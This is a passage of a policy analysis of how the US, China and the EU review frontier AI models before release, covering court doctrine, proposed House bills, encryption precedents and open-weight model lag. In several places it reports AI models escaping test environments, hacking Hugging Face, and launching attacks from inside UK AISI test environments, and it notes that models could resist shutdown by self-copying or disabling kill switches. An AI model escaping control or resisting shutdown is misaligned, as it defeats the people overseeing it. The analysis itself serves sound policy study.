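| Safeguard | June 2026 order | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed time | The ban had no end date | Officials get up to 30 days before the first outside partners; the wait before public release has no limit |
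| Prompt court review | No special procedure, and export law blocks the usual kind of suit | None; the executive order creates no enforceable rights |
| Government must go to court and prove its case | Anthropic had to satisfy officials | Officials need not prove anything, but the developer may legally release the model anyway |

The June order could fail these conditions and still be lawful. Anthropic would first have to show that the order restricted protected speech. The government would then cite the Supreme Court's 2002 park-permit decision to argue that the conditions do not apply. But that decision still requires clear standards, and Lutnick gave none for approving a licence. Applications under the military-intelligence rule also start with a presumption of denial.

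The framework is much easier to defend if it is really voluntary. A developer who may ignore the reviewer's advice faces no prior restraint, and neither did cryptographers who submitted papers to the NSA under the 1981 system.

### When a request becomes coercion

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. It alleged that she had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it ended its relationships with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it with government action to suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, how the company understood the message,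 and whether the official mentioned consequences.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 fits only part of that description. Officials had power over OpenAI, and had used it against Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI called the restricted release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it thought it needed the government's goodwill. But OpenAI described a request, and no public evidence shows that anyone threatened the company. The order against Anthropic alone is probably not enough to show coercion, because most regulators have penalised some company at some point. If an official had told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 might get a similar letter, the case for coercion would be strong.

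*Vullo* would also help OpenAI only if releasing a model counts as speech. If a court treated GPT-5.6 as an ordinary product, OpenAI would have to argue that officials lacked legal authority to delay its release. The export law's exemption from ordinary court review might not cover a request made outside that law, but judges may still decide that a mere request is not a decision they can review.

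OpenAI's customers would also need evidence that it delayed the launch because of the government, not for its own reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked their injuries to what officials did.

Anthropic could argue that the export order was retaliation, which would avoid the question of whether a model is speech. The government may not punish a company for its public statements, and EFF argues that the Pentagon did so when it named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over military uses of Claude. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found one of the Pentagon's designations to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court had upheld a parallel one under a different law. Neither ruling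 was about the export order, and Anthropic would still need evidence that the dispute with the Pentagon was the reason for that order.

### What a test case would need

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export, or whether the First Amendment limits government review of a model before release. The closest case was a suit that Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech filed on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and that no export category covered access to a hosted model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had a contract to use Fable 5, so it could point to a concrete loss. It dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented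 it.

The government could end another case in the same way. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that is already over if it is likely to happen again and too brief to litigate in time. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls, which would support hearing such a case, especially if Anthropic brought it. But a developer that depends on officials' goodwill has good reason not to sue them.

The export question would be clearest in a case about a hosted model where no weights or code were transferred and an order was still in force. A university researcher whom officials had barred from publishing weights would be a better plaintiff for the First Amendment question. The researcher would have to explain in detail how colleagues use the weights to exchange ideas, which Defense Distributed failed to do for its gun files. In either case, the judge would also need test results showing what the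 model could do that available models could not.

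## Mandatory review in China and Europe, and the American proposals

The United States reviewed frontier models in 2026 without a law written for the purpose. China has required companies to submit public AI services for approval since 2023. The European Union regulates the most capable models but lets companies release them without prior approval. In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress and outside experts proposed several review systems for the United States.

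### How a Chinese company gets approval

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the rules do not cover unpublished research, services offered only abroad, or models that companies use only internally.

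Bit Wise pieced the process together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, who sometimes contradicted one another. It usually went like this:

1. The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is largely a formality, and many products need nothing more.
2. For a public service, the company also assesses the model's security itself. It submits the results with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
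3. The company gives officials test accounts so that they can try the model before launch.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Once they are satisfied, the regulator accepts the filing and the company can launch.

A company that builds an app on another company's approved model needs only a simpler local registration. Either way, the product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

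Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang stresses that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The repeated testing supports Sheehan's view, because a company that cannot launch its model until officials accept it needs their permission, regardless of the legal term for the process.

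### What the Chinese tests look for

Much of the review concerns political content. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains a draft national standard of May 2024 that listed 31 risks. The risks ranged well beyond politics, but the draft required keyword lists and refusal tests only for political content and discrimination. A developer needed a bank of 2,000 test questions, and its model had to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it should not answer. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommended at least 5,000 questions and a 97 percent refusal rate, because provincial officials often demanded more than the draft required.

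The draft did not require developers to try to jailbreak their models. An earlier technical document had included an instruction to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological weapons, but it gave no details, and the draft omitted it. A Chinese approval is therefore poor evidence about the hacking abilities that alarmed American officials in 2026. The regulator's own tests are secret and may cover more, although everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first.

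### What China's record shows about speed

Approval typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing's city government reported in February 2026 that it had cut its average to two months by giving companies individual guidance (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is still about twice the government access period in Executive Order 14409.

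By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026.

These totals don't show how strict the review is, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. The registry also lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and most upgrades never appear.

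Graylin and Rosenwasser correctly argue that China has shown that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the industry's late start to heavy regulation. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, but the paper reports that many Chinese models soon became competitive.

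China's record doesn't show whether the review slowed those companies, because nobody knows how quickly they would have moved without it. They could also keep training new models while they waited, or launch abroad first, so delaying a product didn't necessarily delay research. Companies can correct many political answers with filters and retraining. A serious test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might take longer than a review of political answers, and the problem might be harder to fix.

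### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order against Anthropic cut off that kind of access.

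The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The list is not yet final, but exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

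### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.

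New models have had to meet the Act's general-purpose rules since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force a week earlier, postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

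Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested do not show whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

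The developer doesn't have to wait for any of this before a release. An order issued after release can still stop a hosted model but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight one, so the EU relies heavily on the developer's own testing for open-weight models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with four colleagues. It would apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and would add duties as a company grows.

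The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out those duties. Every covered developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time of its release. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and let the verifier see their unredacted records at any time.

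None of these companies would need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This power would also cover models still in development or used only internally. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary.

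The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Before issuing it, officials would have to let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to disclose the information it had relied on and show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would require written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

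These protections, which Anthropic lacked in June, partly meet *Freedman*'s safeguards. They fall short on court review because a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge heard the case.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar officials, including the President, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Emergency export orders might still be possible, because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

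The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". In a repeat of the June dispute, that exclusion would not cover Anthropic's main defence, which was that other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done. The company would have to rely on another part of the definition, which counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available".

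Critics object that the bill would displace state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, the broader package it came from. The reply on state laws is that the bill displaces them only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and leaves states free to protect children and enforce general laws. That is a fair answer to the fear of a ban on all state regulation, but it doesn't explain why employees who report a danger should have less protection than in the earlier package.

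### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from hosting an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a serious incident.

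The bill's definition of an incident covers only events outside structured testing, such as a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, escaping its developer's control, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

That last condition may not cover the events that prompted the bill. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites two. In the first, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this began during a test, lawyers could argue about whether it met the condition. The second was the export order against Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, the bypass behind that order caused no incident of the kind the bill describes, so the bill would probably not have given officials any power over Fable 5. The bill also would not have stopped them from using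 export law.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that capable models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. This is a good reason to doubt that a switch would always work, but also to make companies build and check one before an emergency. Businesses worry that a tool they depend on could suddenly become unavailable (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The bill partly addresses this concern by directing officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

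| | China | European Union | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review or an order | Launch of a public service | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Reviewer | Internet regulator | AI Office | Commerce Secretary, with outside verifiers for the largest companies | Homeland Security Secretary |
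| Time limit | Usually two to five months | None before release | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None on the order |
| Power to block | Yes, before launch | Yes, usually after release | Yes, at any stage | Yes, after an incident |
| Appeal | The company revises the model and tries again | EU courts | Hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
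| Publicity | Successful filings only | List of models with systemic risk | Final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress |

### Approval on the model of medicines

Neither House bill would make a company prove its model is safe before release, as drug makers must for a new medicine. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for such a system in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a version with binding tests and a government power to block unsafe releases in a June 2026 essay. His endorsement reversed the company's long-standing position.

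Under this kind of review, a federal agency would decide on every planned release of a powerful enough model. Congress would still have to settle the deadline, the appeal process and the amount of publicity, which the comparison with medicines does not determine. A Senate bill proposed in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have introduced part of this system. It called for mandatory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

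The usual objection to licensing is that it would slow American companies as they compete with China. China's own approval system weakens that argument only somewhat, because its review is mainly about content. The comparison with medicines has a deeper problem, because a drug stays the same after its trials while developers keep changing their models, and testers cannot prove that nobody will ever find a new jailbreak. An agency would have to decide how much risk to accept, as drug regulators do, but with much less experience. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that a review tied to release would miss dangers from models that companies use only internally.

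A deadline would limit the delay but could make the review ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, under which CAISI could not block a model and a developer could release it if the tests were late. The institute concluded that such a rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In 2026, CAISI was far from having that capacity.

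### Smaller changes to the present system

The Center for American Progress, which called the current arrangement licensing in disguise, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model. It suggests that Congress grant a clear but temporary power to do so. Whatever law officials used to restrict a model, they would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The proposal specifies neither a trigger nor an exact time limit. Congressional override is its weakest part and would protect a developer less than prompt court review, because a president could veto a resolution that lifted his own order, and Congress rarely acts within weeks.

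The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would keep the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 and its 30 days of government access. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access.

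Another assessor would add time and cost. The federation replies that these centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. They don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure. Publishing the partner criteria would take little effort and would at least let a bank left off the list see why.

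### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these plans depend on identifying the right models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law should focus instead on the companies that build them, as he has also argued with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. A fixed threshold of computing power covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper, and eventually includes those of small companies that can't afford to comply. It can also miss important models, as many thresholds did with the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Developers also update their models' weights almost weekly, so it's unclear when an updated model counts as a new one and needs another review.

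Rules for a company could cover its security, its internal use of AI and all its models at once. Ball's own version is voluntary, and a company that stayed out could release models as it does now. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify companies that took part. In return, those companies would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

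One objection is that certifiers would compete for business by being lenient. Ball expects some competition to be useful and includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". A harder case is a company that cheaply builds a dangerous model but is too small for the rules to cover. Ball answers that new dangers are most likely to appear first at the frontier, where only a few large companies work. That is true of the first model with a dangerous ability, but less so of later ones, which smaller companies may release with open weights.

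The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers developers based on the amount of computing used for a model, and it sets most of their duties based on the company's revenue and spending.

### Congress after the November elections

Neither House bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins had already judged a major AI law in 2026 unlikely. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless these two pass by 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

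Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but noted that it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). He would have a particular reason to veto a bill that took away his administration's power to restrict models under export law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would almost certainly need Republican votes.

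## What encryption and frontier AI have in common as objects of review, and where they differ

Critics and supporters of AI controls both cite the encryption disputes of the 1990s as a precedent. Encryption software has a lot in common with open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but much less with models that stay on their developers' servers.

| | Encryption software | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
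|---|---|---|---|
| What officials review | A cipher with one job | A general-purpose model, its safeguards and the service around it | A general-purpose model whose safeguards users can remove |
| Copying | Easy, even from a book | Users never receive the weights | Easy to copy, harder to run |
| Makers | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A handful of companies | Many more, with Chinese companies in the lead |
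| Measure of danger | Key length, if the cipher has no shortcut | Scores on tests that models outgrow | Scores on tests that models outgrow |
| Recall | Impossible | The company can switch it off | Impossible |
| What the NSA gains from a weak product | It can read more messages | Little | Little |

### What officials examine and how they measure danger

A tester can check a cipher against a known answer, as the State Department did with 40-bit software. A frontier model performs thousands of tasks, and its safety also depends on filters that the developer can change quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so officials could not judge either from the weights alone.

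Encryption and AI models also threaten different people. Strong encryption protects its users, and officials objected to it because it kept them from reading messages. An AI model can help its user break into someone else's computer. Withholding strong encryption left the public less safe from thieves, while withholding a model may protect the public, though it also denies defenders a tool for fixing security flaws.

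Encryption could be debated in terms of key length, a public number, but hacking ability has no comparable measure. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot performed on ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw and has to build a working attack. The results are success rates with error bars, which can be used to rank models but not to predict how many more break-ins a better model would cause.

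According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat earlier open-weight models but fell far behind the leading American ones, and its safeguards did not stop it from building attacks. Two governments published this assessment about a week before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They could warn people about the model, but neither had licensing power over Moonshot.

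Tests of ability also become too easy as models improve. After Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the institute built harder simulations, including one called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved it in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family whose launch was delayed by officials in June, never solved it. A test that a model always passes can't show how much better the next one is, so a threshold based on it would soon need replacing.

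Key lengths, like AI tests, become outdated as technology improves. Cheaper computers made a 56-bit key less safe every year, but people could forecast that decline and plan for it. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting when the next AI model will beat a test.

### Copying, makers and recall

A model's weights are as easy to copy as any large program. The weights of the smaller version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are 320 billion numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

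Running such a model takes far more hardware than PGP did, but an attacker can rent it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and about $85 with the closed models it resembled. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The need for expensive chips therefore does more to delay the spread of a given ability than to prevent it.

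A small staff can review the best hosted models because so few companies make them. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models and described the open-weight market as far more crowded. Encryption was never concentrated in so few companies. One programmer wrote PGP, and surveys found hundreds of foreign encryption products.

Encryption software and hosted AI models differ even more in whether they can be withdrawn after release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Neither PGP nor an open-weight model could be withdrawn this way, because users have their own copies.

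### The argument from foreign availability

The common argument against controls on American AI models is that the controls will fail for the same reason encryption controls did. Its proponents say that foreigners could make or copy strong encryption, so the rules mainly hurt American companies and their customers. They say foreigners can now make or copy strong AI models too. The study *Sovereign by necessity* and Christopher Soghoian make versions of this argument.

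The controls on encryption did not keep strong ciphers from determined buyers, but they did slow the spread of encryption in ordinary products. The premise about encryption is therefore too strong, and the history better supports the narrower claim that controls on easily copied software delay its spread but have drawbacks. For AI, the important question is how long the delay would last.

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. UK AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and its simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's broader index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task each kind of model can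 finish. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on another general index.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
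| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open-weight model, 177 for the best American one |

The estimates don't agree on a trend. The gap has narrowed on UK AISI's tests, which put it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and that figure rises by one every day until a better open-weight model appears.

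The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind where the questions were secret. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, which would make the open-weight models look better than they are. UK AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best performance from each one. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, and including them would widen the gap.

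Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department treated it as too dangerous for foreigners. Less than five months later, by 4 November, anyone, including foreigners, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a free model that scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index of general ability. The index does not measure hacking separately, and open-weight models seem to trail by more in hacking than in general ability.

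But a few months' lag matters more for a model than for a cipher. A foreign 128-bit cipher protected messages as well as an American one, and would keep doing so for decades. A model six months behind the frontier can still attack neglected software, but it will do worse against software that defenders have already checked with a better model.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the company's improved methods of directing models and filtering their reports, so early access explains only part of the increase.

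Few organisations can repair software that quickly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the bottleneck is now confirming reports, writing fixes and installing them, rather than finding flaws. The paper cites Anthropic's claim that its Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, but notes that the company did not publish the underlying data. The government's clearinghouse for such flaws, Gold Eagle, may help a little. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said that officials had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

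A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Working backwards from a fix used to take scarce experts, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working attacks from eight of them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker no longer needs a closed model for this. Running GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A head start is therefore worth most for software that updates itself within days, and much less for equipment that its owners rarely update.

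Whether a government delay lengthens the head start depends on how the rival is made. Suppose a closed model is ready today and an open-weight rival will match it in 195 days. Officials take the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and trusted partners then have the model for another 30 days before the public gets it.

| | Partners' head start | Public's head start |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 195 days | 195 days |
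| Delay, and the rival's makers work independently | 165 days | 135 days |
| Delay, and the rival's makers must first copy the public model | 225 days | 195 days |

In the middle case, the delay leaves defenders less time unless officials use their 30 days to get flaws fixed. In the last case, it gives the partners an extra month, because the rival arrives 60 days later. Real developers probably fall between these cases, since they do their own research but can also train on the answers of released models. A short review is therefore most useful when it gives the model to people who can fix flaws, rather than simply holding it back.

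Some researchers doubt that defenders need the head start that much. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", came soon afterwards. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

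The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because many of them may reflect defenders finding flaws first. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already measurably changing how fast attackers exploit flaws, as well as how fast people find them. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies working harder to keep systems safe and public infrastructure failing. His view will be hard to defend if open-weight models repeatedly cause infrastructure failures, but the case for delaying closed models will be weaker if they don't.

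### The state's hold on a few companies

Leicht's *Locked Down* argues the opposite, that governments can control AI much better than they controlled encryption. Encryption escaped control because the technology was too intangible, he writes, while AI depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill. A state that controls advanced chips and the companies using them could use its best models to watch for rivals. Leicht expects such control to grow and can imagine it lasting, though he doesn't welcome it.

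The events of June 2026 support his argument. One letter took Fable 5 off the market, and one request delayed GPT-5.6. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials could refuse Netscape an export licence, but they could not stop Americans from using a program they already had.

The government has much less control over open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Leicht accepts that the filters that satisfied officials about Fable 5 would never work for a model whose users can remove them. He expects officials to instead press cloud companies and government suppliers not to use such models. That might keep the models out of American businesses, but it would hardly affect a criminal who rents hardware abroad. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

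Makers of open-weight models can also choose to delay release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's test scores first and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with chosen security partners. Two weeks is short, but Z.ai was following the same idea as the American framework without an American order to do so.

New evidence could weaken either side's case. Foreign availability would be a much weaker objection to controls if Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, or if the gap in hacking ability grew from months to years. But if an open-weight model took the lead, or small groups could train frontier models on ordinary hardware, the state would lose most of the hold that Leicht describes. On present evidence, controls can keep the newest abilities out of most people's hands for several months, which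 is not long enough to make repairs unnecessary.

### A weakness in the product or knowledge of new attacks

Key escrow and short keys put a weakness in every copy of a product, and Dual EC apparently did so in secret. Testing a model doesn't have to change it, and when testers find a flaw in its safeguards, the developer can fix it. The NSA also has less reason to want weak safeguards than weak encryption. It could read more foreign messages if companies sold 40-bit software, but it gains little if criminals can get past Fable 5's safeguards. This difference in incentives applies to both hosted and open-weight models, and it is a reason not to treat every government test as a new Clipper chip.

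Testing creates its own risks. Each outside group with access to a powerful model is another possible route for stealing it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models have launched attacks from inside UK AISI's test environments.

Early access also teaches an intelligence agency new ways to attack. If the NSA runs a strong model on widely used software, it may find flaws that nobody else knows about. The agency reportedly uses Mythos already, according to Resilient Cyber.The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for spying through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published its rules in a charter in November 2017:

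1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not publicly known, reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't reach agreement, a board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA, decides by majority vote. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
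4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

These rules do not depend on who or what found the flaw, so they cover one that an agency finds with an AI model. They do not cover a flaw that a company finds and reports only to the software's maker. If a company tells the government about a flaw in confidence, the charter lets a non-disclosure agreement limit what officials can pass on. Agreements that protect AI developers' secrets could therefore also stop officials from reporting a flaw to the people who need to fix it.

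The number of flaws may be a bigger problem than the rules. The Director of National Intelligence's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. *After the Flood*, an essay by Daniel and Jason Healey (2026), argues that the process must change to handle the coming flood of flaws found by AI. A board that weighs flaws individually could not keep up with thousands, and those in any backlog would stay secret by default.

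Under the charter, the NSA takes responsibility for flaws in any cryptographic function it has certified or approved and submits them to the process. If the undisclosed weaknesses in the December cryptography findings affect such a function, the agency with the most to gain from keeping them secret would also present the case. The government has not announced whether it put these findings through the process.

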